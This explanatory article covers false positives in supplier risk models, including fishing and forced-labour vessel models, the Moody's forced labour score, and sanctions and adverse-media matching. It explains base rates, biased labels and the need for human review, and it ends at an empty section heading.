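# False positives and human review in models that flag suspicious suppliers

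## What a supplier risk model does and how its errors are counted

A supplier risk model is a statistical program that ranks businesses by how likely each one is to be breaking a rule. The rule may concern forced labour, customs duty, fishing grounds, food safety, or subcontracting to factories the buyer never approved. A supplier is a business that provides goods or services to a buyer, and a site is one place where it works, such as a factory, farm or vessel. Suppliers hide most of these violations, and no brand or inspectorate has enough staff to check every site. Brands and inspectorates can use the ranking to send inspectors where they are most likely to find violations.

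Most violations are rare or rarely recorded, so a model can classify the great majority of suppliers correctly and still flag mostly innocent ones.

### Who scores suppliers

Companies often buy their scores from specialist vendors. Galit Sarfaty interviewed technology firms, consultants and human rights advocates, and did case studies of two vendors, Sayari and Assent. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Accountability by Algorithm* (2026), she argues that such firms decide what counts as a human rights risk and how severe it is. Counting a flag as an error requires a definition of the violation, and when a company buys its scores, the vendor has written part of that definition.

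Customs services score shipments because they can inspect only a few of them. The model in *GraphFC* (2023), a study of importers who under-declare the value of their goods, gives each transaction a fraud score and an estimate of the extra revenue that an inspection would bring in. In the United States, Customs and Border Protection's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Supply Chain Management* (2025) lists risk assessment and inspection targeting among the agency's uses of AI. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), a report on goods that exporters route through third countries to avoid tariffs, describes a larger system under development, the "Detective Border". Its algorithms compare a shipment's declared origin, route and components with expected patterns, and direct officers to the most likely offenders. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion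 crackdown* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much of the rerouted trade is illicit and how much reflects real changes in where companies make things.

Other models are intended for labour inspectors and auditors. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026) presents a prototype that scores job advertisements for signs of forced labour so that auditors and regulators can step in early.

### From raw data to a decision

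Supplier risk models use very different kinds of data. Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2021), in *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, used 32,477 clothing orders that a middleman in Asia had placed with 226 factories. Each record gave the quantity, price and dates, and showed whether the factory had passed the order to an unapproved workshop. The middleman's auditors noted this on routine visits, without telling the factories that they were keeping count. McDonald, Costello and colleagues (2021), in *Satellites can reveal global extent of forced labor*, used 27 features drawn from ships' tracking signals and vessel characteristics, including hours at sea, distance from port and long gaps in transmission. Wang, Montabon and Rozier (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Feature Extraction for Identifying Forced Labor in Supply Chains*, used news reports of cases that the authorities had uncovered, because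 other records of forced labour are sparse and often deliberately corrupted.

Fishing boats are a convenient example of how such data about a supplier lead to a decision. Watson, Ames and colleagues (2023) developed a working system on the US West Coast at the request of fisheries investigators, and describe it in *Fishery catch records support machine learning-based prediction of illegal fishing*. Boats there may fish within three nautical miles of shore under state rules. Farther out, in federal waters, they may need a federal permit and must carry a transmitter that reports their position. A boat with neither should stay inshore, but its position is hard to check without a transmitter.

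Suppose an inshore boat lands 600 kilograms of sablefish, a deep-water species, at Moss Landing in California. The boat is hypothetical, but the reporting system is real. The boat must report its catch, and the landing record is the raw data. Two models have already learned from 8,504 earlier landings what catches from each zone look like. A trained observer was aboard for those trips, so the true location was on file. That recorded location is the label, which is the answer a model learns from.

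Each model now gives the new landing a risk score, here the predicted probability that the fish came from federal waters. Suppose the scores are 0.93 and 0.94. To be flagged, a record must score above the threshold of 0.5, and the two models' scores must be within 1.5 percentage points of each other. At eight ports close to deep water, where a boat can catch sablefish legally inshore, the weight of sablefish must also exceed a local minimum, which is 481 kilograms at Moss Landing. Our boat's landing meets every condition, so the system flags it.

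The system runs once a month and puts its flags on a dashboard. An investigator then reviews the record and reaches a finding of confirmed, cleared or unresolved. Most early investigations led to something mundane, such as an expired permit or a transmitter that was broken or switched off. Suppose our boat's permit has lapsed. The violation is real and the finding is "confirmed", but whether to send a reminder or impose a penalty is a separate decision, and the score of 0.93 doesn't help with it.

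Between 2017 and 2023 the system took in 57,401 landing records and flagged 564 of them, about 1%. Three vessels accounted for 172 of the flags.

### Decision support and automated decisions

A supplier risk model can be used for decision support, where a flag prompts a person to review the case. In an automated decision, the flag causes software to block the order, hold the shipment or remove the supplier from the approved list before anyone has reviewed the case. The same model can serve either purpose, depending on what the organisation connects to the flag.

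*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a paper on accountability in organisations that use AI, treats scoring a supplier and approving one as different kinds of task, which is a principled reason to keep the two steps separate. Anyone can check a score by comparing its inputs with its outputs, and a vendor can back it with a service agreement. An approval commits the organisation to a contract and its consequences, so named people and committees are responsible for it.

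In practice, decision support can be hard to distinguish from an automatic penalty. Caro and colleagues propose a decision-support tool that would flag risky clothing orders before the buyer places them, then suggest other factories or make the user justify the original choice. But a buyer who accepts every suggestion takes work away from the flagged factories without examining any of them, which has the same effect on those factories as an automatic penalty. The White House report is ambiguous for a different reason. It describes directing officers to likely offenders, which is decision support, but also a system built to "identify, track, and intercept" goods in real time, which may or may not let an officer check the goods before they are intercepted.

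### A commercial example: the Moody's forced labour score

A buyer can't interpret the forced labour score sold by Moody's, the credit rating and risk data company, without knowing its scale and risk zones. Moody's *Understanding forced labor* credits the scoring algorithm to the Rights Lab at the University of Nottingham. The score runs from 0 to 100, and higher means riskier. According to Moody's *Forced labor risk assessment check*, 0 to 29 is the green "lower risk" zone, 30 to 59 is amber or "emerging risk", and 60 to 100 is red or "higher risk". Each zone has three sub-bands, and the highest of the nine, "severe", starts at 87.

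Three weighted parts make up the total. Moody's *Forced labor risk assessment model* gives the number of metrics behind each:

- The business part has 10 metrics, among them workforce turnover, worker voice and pressure on the balance sheet.
- The industry part has 26, ranging from migrant workers' rights and wage levels to carbon emissions.
- The country part has 33, including corruption, armed conflict and anti-slavery law.

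Only the business part is about how the firm itself operates. The other two parts depend on the industries and places in which the firm, its subsidiaries and its suppliers work, and a well-run factory can do little about them short of moving. Moody's describes the score as the likelihood that severe labour exploitation "may take root and persist", together with the resilience to respond to it, so the score measures exposure. It is a weighted sum, not a probability calibrated against how often violations occur, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60 in every 100 such firms use forced labour.

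The buyer sets a maximum score for each of the three parts, and the check flags a supplier by returning "Fail" if any part exceeds its maximum, whatever the total. Moody's says that it cannot advise on where to set these maximums. A hypothetical supplier might score 10 for business, 20 for industry and 55 for country. If the parts had equal weight, its total would be about 28, in the green zone, but it would still fail if the country maximum were 50.

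Some of the information comes from a questionnaire that the supplier fills in. The model gives any metric with missing data the highest possible risk score, so blank answers count against the supplier. A "Fail" can therefore mean poor practice, a risky location or an unfinished form, and the buyer has to open the sub-scores to find out which. The supplier does not see the result. Moody's presents the assessment as a first step in due diligence.

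### Counting right and wrong flags

Once a threshold is in place, every scored supplier falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a flagged supplier that is in violation, and a false positive is a flagged supplier that is not. A false negative is a supplier in violation that the model did not flag. A true negative is an innocent supplier that it left alone. With TP, FP, FN and TN for the numbers in each group, three rates describe how the model performs:

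- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged suppliers that are in violation.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of suppliers in violation that the model flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of innocent suppliers that the model flags anyway.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are false. A false positive rate of 8% means that the model flags 8% of innocent suppliers. The share of flags that are false also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all scored suppliers that are in violation.

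An invented example shows how much the base rate matters. A buyer scores 10,000 suppliers, of which 200 (2%) are in violation. The model has a recall of 90%, so it flags 180 of the 200 and misses 20. Its false positive rate is 8%, so it also flags 784 of the 9,800 innocent suppliers. Of the 964 suppliers flagged, 180 are in violation, which is a precision of about 19%.

Now keep the model exactly as it is and let 20% of the suppliers be in violation.

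| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers in violation | 200 | 2,000 |
| Innocent suppliers | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| True positives | 180 | 1,800 |
| False negatives | 20 | 200 |
| False positives | 784 | 640 |
| True negatives | 9,016 | 7,360 |
| All flags | 964 | 2,440 |
| Precision | 19% | 74% |

Precision rises from 19% to 74%, though the model is no better at telling a guilty supplier from an innocent one. The number of false positives hardly moves. What changes is that there are ten times as many violations for the model to catch. For a base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, the general formula is

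precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

When b is small, the second term of the denominator dominates unless f is also very small. For half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 2%, the model in the example would need a false positive rate of about 1.8% at the same recall.

Flags with a precision of 19% are still useful. A supplier picked at random has a 2% chance of being in violation, so an inspector working through the flagged list will find violations about nine times as often as one who visits suppliers at random. By comparison, *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers* (2017) cites a survey in which border officers who chose travellers to search by their own judgement were only 1.3 times as efficient as random sampling. But a precision of 19% is too low to treat a flag as proof of a violation. A buyer who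 dropped all 964 flagged suppliers would drop 784 innocent businesses. Choosing the threshold means weighing that harm against the 20 missed violations.

### Why "90% accurate" is not enough

Vendors and researchers often quote accuracy, which is the share of all suppliers that the model classifies correctly, or (TP + TN) divided by the total. In the invented example, accuracy is 92% at the low base rate and just under 92% at the high one. A buyer who saw only those figures would not know that four-fifths of the flagged suppliers are false positives at the low base rate, compared with a quarter at the high one. At a base rate of 2%, a model that flags nobody is 98% accurate, six points higher than the useful model in the example.

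The clothing orders show the same thing with real data. In one test, Caro and colleagues included a dummy model that predicted no unauthorised subcontracting anywhere. It was 62% accurate but caught no cases. A model that used only the details of each order was 67% accurate, but its recall was about 21%. Adding each factory's own record raised accuracy to 84%, with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 7.9%.

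They then repeated the test with more of the data for training and a later, smaller set of orders for testing. The accuracy of the model with factory records barely changed, at 82%, even though its recall was now 92% and its false positive rate 28%. A factory that kept to the rules was more than three times as likely as before to have an order flagged.

The earlier test had a false positive rate of 7.9%, close to the 8% in the invented example, but its precision works out to about 84%. Precision is this high because nearly 38% of the test orders had gone to unapproved workshops, which is a high base rate. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would fall to about 15% for a violation that affects 2% of orders.

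A model's performance figures depend on the mix of cases used to test it, and test sets usually contain a far higher share of violations than real life does. In *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment*, 164 of the 464 advertisements (35%) were linked to confirmed forced labour. An auditor scoring every advertisement on an ordinary job site should expect a far smaller share.

The results reported for the fishing models need the same care. Watson and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall of about 97% each. But 53% of the landings in the test came from federal waters, and the test measured where a boat had fished. Fishing in federal waters is legal for a boat with the right permit and a working transmitter. Investigators want to find the boats without them, most of which presumably stay inshore. The published figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 3.3%. The system left about 40,000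 landings unflagged. If that many landings truly came from state waters, a 3.3% rate would produce some 1,300 wrong predictions, more than twice the 564 flags the system raised. The extra conditions on a flag probably screen out many of these errors, but the 97% precision from the test still does not carry over to the flags on an investigator's dashboard.

A buyer who hears "90% accurate" should therefore ask for the four counts at the threshold they will use, the share of violations in the test data, and the definition of a violation. Sometimes nobody has all four counts. McDonald and colleagues' model rated between 14% and 26% of some 16,000 fishing vessels as high-risk for forced labour, and recognised at least 92% of the known cases. In the main version of the model, those cases came from 22 vessels. There was no record of which other vessels were innocent, so the researchers could estimate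 recall but not directly count false positives. They accept that some of the high-risk vessels may be false positives, and suggest using the results to target inspections.

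## Why innocent suppliers are flagged

Some false positives are unavoidable because an honest supplier can resemble an offender by chance. Many others have causes that the people running the model can find and often remove. The model may predict something other than the harm it is meant to detect, or its labels may come from a few heavily monitored places. A supplier's score may depend mainly on its country, or the supplier may be matched to another company's record. Models used to look for forced labour on fishing vessels have several of these faults, and their developers have published enough detail for outsiders to trace them.

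### A target that only stands in for the harm

A model learns to predict its labels, which rarely record the harm itself. Forced labour, for example, is work that a person does under threat of a penalty and did not offer freely. It is hard to observe directly, so researchers rely on 11 indicators from the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), including debt bondage, withheld wages, isolation and excessive overtime.

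McDonald and colleagues labelled a vessel "positive" if a report linked it to at least one of these indicators. Joo, McDonald and colleagues rebuilt the model with a similar rule in *Towards a responsible machine learning approach to identify forced labor in fisheries* (2023), accepting a case if testimony, an arrest, a detention or a prosecution pointed to at least one indicator. A vessel whose crew worked illegal overtime without coercion could meet that test. A model trained on such labels can therefore correctly match a vessel to the labelled ones even when its crew is not working under threat.

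The input data can also leave out facts that would clear a supplier. In Global Fishing Watch's *In Conversation with Rocío Joo*, an interview by the organisation that supplies the tracking data, Joo says that long periods at sea with many fishing hours could be a red flag "unless multiple crew shifts are in place". Satellite data don't show how crew shifts are organised. Clothing models have a similar problem because an unauthorised subcontractor is only a proxy for bad working conditions.

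If reviews repeatedly find that the prediction was correct but nobody was harmed, that is a sign that the model's target is a poor stand-in for harm. To see this pattern, reviewers have to record both whether each prediction was correct and whether there was harm. If there usually wasn't, the organisation needs a different target, or at least a flag that states exactly what the model predicted.

### Labels from the places where people looked

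Joo and colleagues collected 358 reported cases by searching online in 11 languages for terms such as "slavery", "death of crew" and "buried at sea", and by taking further cases from campaign groups. These are selective labels, meaning labels that exist only where someone chose to look. The researchers say the cases reflect the contacts of reporters and organisations, the fisheries that already attract attention, and the search terms and languages the researchers chose. Global Fishing Watch's *New study unveils risk of forced labor in fisheries* acknowledges the same "sample selection bias" in the 2021 model.

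The counts for each type of fishing gear show this effect. Longliners trail a long line of baited hooks, squid jiggers use lures, purse seiners encircle a shoal with a net, and trawlers tow a net. The counts are in vessel-years, each covering one vessel's record for one calendar year, because reports rarely give exact dates of abuse. During training, the researchers matched the reported cases with an equal number of randomly chosen unlabelled ones. The table's "balanced sample" column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of each gear's vessel-years that would be reported cases in such a mix.

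| Gear | Reported cases | Unlabelled vessel-years | Reported share in a balanced sample | Share the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longliners | 40 (56%) | 20,887 (19%) | 74% | 79% |
| Squid jiggers | 14 (19%) | 6,022 (6%) | 78% | 93% |
| Purse seiners | 7 (10%) | 5,310 (5%) | 66% | 63% |
| Trawlers | 11 (15%) | 75,037 (70%) | 18% | 6% |

A model that used only a vessel's gear type would produce roughly the same shares as the balanced sample. The actual model used gear type and about 30 other features, and its flags follow the same order.

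This has two possible explanations. Joo and colleagues think forced labour may well be more common in the high-seas fleets. They cite an estimate that most of the high-seas grounds now fished would be unprofitable without cheap labour and subsidies, and they note that long trips isolate a crew. Trawlers mostly stay nearer the coast and call at port more often. The other explanation is that journalists and campaigners concentrated on longliners and squid jiggers, and the model learned which fleets they had investigated. Both would produce the same table, so only inspections of vessels chosen at random from each fleet could distinguish between them.

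Anyone running a supplier model can check whether the labelled violations and the flags both come mostly from one country or product. If they do, the model may be reflecting where people looked for violations in the past. Low recall in a group with few labels is another sign, and the model discussed here recognised only 5 of the 11 reported trawler cases. The remedy is to collect labels from the neglected groups. Until then, it is safer to compare suppliers within a group than across groups. The problem can also grow once a model is in use, because people begin to use its flags to choose which suppliers to examine.

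### No confirmed innocent cases to learn from

An ordinary classifier needs both positive and negative examples. McDonald and colleagues spent over a year finding reports that named specific vessels, but they could not find a public list of vessels free of forced labour. They therefore used positive-unlabelled learning, a method for data in which some cases are known to be positive and the rest are unknown.

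Their main model used 22 known cases and 66,314 unlabelled vessel-years. (Joo and colleagues report 21 and 66,336.) The unlabelled set contains innocent vessels and undetected offenders in unknown proportions, so the score can only measure how closely a vessel resembles the reported cases. The features that mattered most were engine power, maximum distance from port, number of voyages and daily fishing hours. An honest vessel with a big engine that makes a few long, distant trips will tend to score high, and the data included no confirmed honest vessels of that kind to correct the pattern.

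Swartz and colleagues (2021) objected to the model in *AIS-based profiling of fishing vessels falls short as a 'proof of concept'*, a letter in the journal that had published it. (AIS, the Automatic Identification System, broadcasts a ship's identity and position.) They wrote that the researchers had built profiles from reported vessels and then searched a database for similar ones. They had "strong reservations" about the limited dataset, the assumptions and the validation, and urged the researchers to consider how the work might misinform policy. *Trouble at Sea* (Hancock, Hui and colleagues, 2024), a study of technology in maritime human rights investigations, cites the letter for the concern that bias in the data and analysis makes human misreading more dangerous.

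McDonald, Costello and colleagues (2021), in *Reply to Swartz et al.*, agreed that data were scarce but defended the method. They had measured the model's 92% recall by ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. They had chosen the threshold that maximised a modified F1 score, which is higher when a model finds more of the known positives and flags fewer vessels. They wrote that, in theory, this minimises both kinds of error and gives them equal weight. They conceded that the approach cannot yield a probability and that biased training data could lead to "unjustified actions with serious human consequences", and they called for more validation. They still supported going ahead because predictive models can inform decisions that are otherwise opaque.

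The reply answers only part of the objection, because cross-validation can't make up for the lack of vessels known to be innocent. It defended the threshold too, but two years later Joo and colleagues, with McDonald as second author, described the threshold as biased because the method for choosing it treats every unlabelled vessel as innocent. They also listed six technical problems with the original model, including the tiny number of positives, the lack of any negative cases and the absence of fairness checks.

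McDonald and colleagues argued that their estimate of forced labour was probably too low. Only 58 of the 193 vessels with documented abuse had transmitted enough AIS data to monitor, and undetected offenders in the unlabelled set make it harder for the model to learn how offenders differ from other vessels. The argument about missing vessels is sound for the worldwide total, but it doesn't show that any particular flagged vessel is an offender, because a model can undercount forced labour worldwide and still flag many innocent vessels.

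### How the 2023 model works

Joo and colleagues kept the positive-unlabelled approach and rebuilt most of the rest:

1. They looked for the vessel in each of the 358 reported cases in the AIS records. Only 72 vessel-years had a match for the right year, and these became the positives.
2. They took 107,256 other vessel-years from 2012 to 2020, with no report against them, as the unlabelled set.
3. They split the data into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then rotated. All cases from one article or report went into the same group, so the model could not score well on a vessel just because it had trained on another from the same story.
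4. In each rotation they trained ten random forests, which are collections of decision trees whose results the software combines. Each forest learned from the reported cases in the training groups and an equal number of unlabelled ones drawn by chance.
5. They repeated the procedure from three random starting points. This gave each vessel-year 30 scores between 0 and 1, which they averaged.
6. They estimated the largest share of unlabelled vessel-years that could be positive, and set the threshold so that the model flagged about that share.

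The last step matters most for false positives. Write α for the unknown share of offenders in the unlabelled set. Let f_p(x) be how common a pattern x is among offenders, f_n(x) how common it is among innocent vessels, and f_u(x) how common it is in the unlabelled set as a whole. Then

f_u(x) = α × f_p(x) + (1 − α) × f_n(x),

and the probability that an unlabelled vessel with pattern x is an offender is

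α × f_p(x) / f_u(x).

Because f_n is unknown, many values of α fit the same data. But the probability α f_p(x) / f_u(x) cannot exceed 1, so α has an upper bound, α*, equal to the smallest value of f_u(x) / f_p(x).

To illustrate the bound with an invented example, suppose that 10,000 unlabelled vessels fall into three score bands, and that known offenders fall into the same bands in the proportions below.

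| Score band | Share of known offenders | Unlabelled vessels | Offenders if there are 3,125 in all | Offenders if there are 500 in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 6,000 | 156 | 25 |
| Middle | 15% | 1,500 | 469 | 75 |
| High | 80% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 400 |

If 80% of offenders score in the high band, and that band holds 2,500 vessels, there can be at most 2,500 / 0.8 = 3,125 offenders, or 31% of all vessels. Reaching that maximum would require every vessel in the high band to be an offender. The data fit 500 offenders just as well, if 2,100 of the high-scoring vessels are honest boats that happen to work in the same way. A threshold set at the upper bound flags the 3,125 highest-scoring vessels in both cases. If there are really 500 offenders, about 430 of those flags are correct, a precision of 14%.

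With real data, the researchers estimated the bound from the scores. For each trial value of α, they calculated every unlabelled vessel's probability of being an offender, capped it at 1, and averaged the results. The average equals α up to the bound. Above the bound, some vessels reach the cap and the average falls below α. The researchers put the bound at 0.28, where the gap between α and the average starts to widen most sharply.

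The bound depends on the assumption that reported offenders are typical of all offenders. If unreported abuse happens on vessels that behave differently, the true share could be higher than 28%.

The finished model flagged 29,734 vessel-years, or 28%. It flagged 64 of the 72 reported cases, a recall of 89%. Among those reported cases, it flagged all the longliners and squid jiggers, five of the seven purse seiners, and fewer than half of the trawlers.

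Joo and colleagues also attached a confidence level to each classification, and 94% of these levels were above 80%. The level measures how consistently a vessel's 30 scores fall on the same side of the threshold. Forests that have all learned the same bias will produce consistent scores, so a reviewer should not read "80% confidence" as an 80% chance of forced labour.

### What 53 certified trawlers can show

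Unlike the earlier model, the 2023 model was tested on vessels with evidence of decent conditions. Under confidentiality agreements, the researchers obtained data on 53 trawlers that government inspectors had certified under the ILO's Work in Fishing Convention. They used these trawlers only to test the model, not to train it. The model classified 98% as negative, which must mean 52 of the 53.

One error in 53 is a false positive rate of about 2%, but with so few vessels, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 10%. The result is also less impressive because the model flags only 5.6% of trawlers. Flagging 5.6% at random would clear 50 of the 53 on average, and would do at least as well as the model about one time in five.

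The test did not cover the fleets that the model flags most. All 53 vessels were trawlers from outside Asia, and there were no confirmed negatives for longliners, squid jiggers or purse seiners. The model flagged 79% of longliner vessel-years, including every reported case. If half of all longliner vessel-years involved forced labour, the model would have to be flagging 58% of the innocent ones. If a fifth did, it would be flagging 74% of them.

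Certification is an imperfect label too. It usually rests on a single inspection in port, and Joo and colleagues say they cannot rule out abuse at sea. Only 20 states had ratified the convention, so certified vessels probably come from the better-regulated part of the industry, where innocent vessels are easiest to recognise.

In the interview, Joo says that a later version, on the same kind of test, classified more than 90% of certified vessels as negative and more than 90% of reported vessels as positive. She adds that the model works only for patterns similar to those in its training data.

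A buyer can spot this weakness when a vendor quotes recall but has no false positive rate, or when a model flags most of a group. The remedy is to keep the cases that reviewers clear, with the reasons, and to gather them from every group the model scores. For example, 53 certified longliners would have been far more informative than 53 certified trawlers.

### Whether overestimation costs little

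Joo and colleagues accept that their threshold may produce too many positives. They argue that this does little harm if the model guides inspections and isn't used as evidence in court, given how little monitoring there is. The argument has considerable merit, because an inspection is a modest burden on an honest crew, while a missed case may leave people trapped at sea for months or years.

But the argument holds only if the flags are selective. When the model flags 93% of squid jiggers, the flags are little help to a port that can inspect only one in ten. The port would have to rank the vessels by score instead, without knowing whether the ranking is reliable among vessels whose data are so similar. Inspecting innocent longliners also leaves less time for trawlers, the fleet in which the model misses most of the known cases.

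A false flag stays on a vessel's record unless a competent inspector comes aboard and clears it. Joo describes a "near-total absence" of labour inspections in fisheries and says that port inspectors often lack the training for them. In Global Fishing Watch's *A Call for Collaboration to Tackle Forced Labor in Fishing*, a contributor with experience in the Pacific says that port inspections there cover fisheries data and the legality of the catch, not forced labour, and doubts whether inspectors would have the confidence to use the model.

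Finally, the flags have to stay with inspectors, but Global Fishing Watch plans for them to be used more widely. Its project page, *Forced Labor at Sea*, says that the work should help guide "inspections and seafood purchasing". Joo wants to add a labour tab to Vessel Viewer, the organisation's tool for looking up individual vessels, and hopes that governments, the seafood industry, unions and journalists will use it. Axios' *Space data can be used to spot possible human rights abuses* (2020) reported that the researchers behind the first model stressed that they were not accusing any specific vessel. A buyer who looks up a boat and finds a warning may not see that disclaimer, and can switch to another boat without inspecting anything.

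Overestimating risk does little harm when a port authority has trained labour inspectors and time to visit the vessels it flags. But when a seafood buyer is choosing between boats, an honest owner can lose the sale. Hancock and colleagues found that most published maritime studies of such tools were proofs of concept, and that it was unclear how far front-line practitioners had adopted the tools.

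### Features that describe a country, an industry or a neighbour

Some features don't describe the supplier itself. *Revealing global risks of labor abuse and illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing* (Selig, Nakayama and colleagues, 2022) combined vessel tracks with experts' judgments of whether particular ports were associated with abuse or illegal fishing (Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions, *New study reveals extent labor abuse and illegal fishing risks*). The resulting model ties a vessel's risk partly to how well the country where it is registered controls corruption. Two vessels that behave identically can therefore receive different scores because they are registered in different countries. The Moody's score is similar, since two of its three parts describe places and industries.

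Country-level data can help a buyer decide which country to visit first, but it produces false positives when applied to individual firms. Suppose that 10% of the factories in one country use forced labour, against 1% elsewhere. A model with only country data has to give every factory in the high-risk country the same score, so it can't identify the 10% that use forced labour. If it flags them all, nine in ten of the flags are wrong.

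Deleting the country from the data does not remove its effect. Joo and colleagues' model uses whether a vessel sails under a flag of convenience (registration in a country with lax rules), but not which country. Gear type carries much of the same information as the country, because 87% of the unlabelled squid jigger vessel-years were Asian-flagged, compared with 8% for trawlers. If the model flagged each gear type at the same rate in every region, it would still flag about 63% of Asian-flagged vessel-years and 17% of the others.

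The researchers checked for bias by region and found similar recall, 88% for vessels flying Asian flags and 92% for the rest. Similar recall doesn't show whether the model flags innocent vessels at similar rates in both groups. Comparing those rates requires vessels from each group that are confirmed to be innocent.

A feature can also describe a vessel's contact with other vessels. Both forced-labour models counted meetings at sea with vessels already reported for forced labour. Global Fishing Watch's *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release* (2026) offers 11 indicators of illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing, including the number of steps between a vessel and a reported forced-labour vessel in the network of meetings at sea. Such features can expose support ships that make abuse possible, but they can also flag an honest boat that once bought fuel from a tanker that supplied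 reported vessels. They also spread the reporters' bias from the vessels they named to every vessel those vessels met.

To check whether a supplier was flagged because of its country or industry, a buyer can change only that field in the data and rescore the supplier. If the flag disappears, the supplier's own conduct wasn't the reason for it. Another sign is that all suppliers from one place have nearly the same score. Showing the country score separately and ranking suppliers against others in the same country and industry will fix much of this. Builders should also look for features that describe the inspection rather than the business. For example, a model of Chicago restaurants included which inspector had visited.

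### Mistaken identity

A model may flag an innocent supplier because it scored someone else's record, even if the scoring itself was correct. Before using a sanctions list, court file or news story, software has to determine whether the name in it belongs to the supplier, a step called entity matching. This usually begins with a rough search for similar names, followed by a closer comparison of dates, addresses and identity numbers.

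*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that comparison fails. OpenSanctions combines sanctions and watchlist data from 293 sources, and its analysts had already decided whether pairs of similar records referred to the same person, company, vessel or other entity. The researchers tested OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher and several language models on a sample of these pairs. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's shares of right and wrong answers.

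| Matcher | Non-matching pairs wrongly joined | Matching pairs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 62% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

The rule-based matcher can mistake two people with the same name for one person. Two men named Khalid Mehmood are on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different national identity numbers and fathers, and one lives in Lahore and the other in Attock, but the matcher gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1.

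The 62% figure is high partly because OpenSanctions deliberately set the matcher's threshold low, so that analysts would see almost every possible match, and because the rough search had already removed the easy non-matches. However, 77% of the pairs in the test were true matches, and a buyer screening ordinary suppliers will find far fewer. If only 1% of candidate pairs were true matches and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of the rule-based matcher's matches would be correct. Even for GPT-4o, an excellent matcher, the share would be only about 20%, or four wrong companies for every right one.

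Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested the next stage, in which an analyst clears the false matches. He created synthetic bank records for 1,200 people on the British and EU sanctions lists and 11,000 people who were not. Many of the innocent customers had the same name as a listed person or nearly the same name. Name matching alone flagged 136 innocent customers for every 1,000 people screened. A simple rule that cleared anyone whose date of birth conflicted with the list cut this to 24. Three language models that a bank can run on its own computers, given the full record and a written policy, cut it to 17, 7 and 0.6.

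The models' advantage came from judging names. A date rule cannot clear a customer who has the same birth date as a listed person but a different surname, whereas a language model can recognise that the surnames differ. However, the models also wrongly cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert. The date rule seemed to miss about as many until Huyut found that 21 test customers had birth dates that conflicted with the list by mistake. Without them, the rule missed nobody. One model treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, another treated reordered or misspelled names as different names, and a third cleared alerts that should have been escalated according to its own explanation. Huyut concludes that such models can reduce the workload only if a fixed date check comes first and a person reviews every doubtful name.

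These customers were people. Companies have no date of birth, but a registration number can serve the same purpose, supported by the address and the owners' names. Spelling differences between languages also make matching harder. Huyut's name search found only 69% of listed people when Arabic names were given in Turkish spellings, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A buyer who loosens the search to catch those spellings will also match more innocent firms.

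Joo and colleagues were cautious in matching forced-labour reports to vessels. They looked for each reported vessel by its radio identity number, then by its International Maritime Organization number and call sign. They used the ship's name only as a last resort, and never when several vessels commonly shared it. That caution helps to explain why they kept only 72 of the 358 cases, as does the fact that many fishing vessels carry no AIS. A wrong match would have accused an innocent vessel and trained the model to treat innocent behaviour as a sign of abuse. Identity numbers can also cause errors. One of Global Fishing Watch's 2026 indicators counts the hours in which two vessels appear to broadcast the same number at once. When that happens, the other boat's movements may be attributed to the number's rightful owner.

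A reviewer can usually recognise mistaken identity quickly, because the names match but another detail conflicts. The remedy is to require a second matching identifier before any outside record affects the score, and to show the reviewer which details matched.

### Outdated and copied news

News screening also has the matching problem. In addition, an article may be out of date, and ten articles may all repeat one claim. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system for anti-money-laundering (AML) checks that retrieves the top ten web results for a person's name. A language model then rates how likely each document is to describe a person of that name, how negative it is, and how risky the reported activity is. The system averages each rating across the documents, and a language model uses all the evidence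 to give a final score from 0 to 1.

None of the three questions covers when the events happened or whether two articles have the same origin. For example, a newspaper might have accused a factory owner of withholding wages in 2016 and then cleared the owner in a correction. If eight of the ten search results are other websites' copies of the accusation, and no website copied the correction, those copies can count as independent confirmation because the final step looks for consistency across documents.

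In the tests, the average score was between 0.73 and 0.86 for people under US sanctions, depending on the language model, and between 0.015 and 0.029 for a "clean" group. The gap is impressive, but a buyer also needs to know the false positive rate, which is the share of clean people who score above the threshold. The averages do not give that rate. An average of 0.02 could mean that everyone scored 0.02, or that 98 people in 100 scored zero and two scored 1.

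The clean group was also easy to classify, because it consisted of computer scientists who publish prolifically, and a web search for one of them mostly finds their own work. A small supplier with a common name and almost no web presence is harder to classify, because most search results will be about someone else. The study also used politically exposed people whose names had Latin-script versions, to suit English-language searches, so the results provide little evidence about suppliers whose coverage is in Chinese, Bengali or Arabic.

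Reviewers can open the sources behind a flag and trace each one to its first publication to check whether the system has counted copies as separate evidence or treated old news as new. If all the sources lead to one old article, the flag rests on one piece of evidence, however many links the system lists. A better system would group copies, store the event's date separately from the web page's date, and search for a later acquittal, correction or settlement before raising a flag.

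### Change since training

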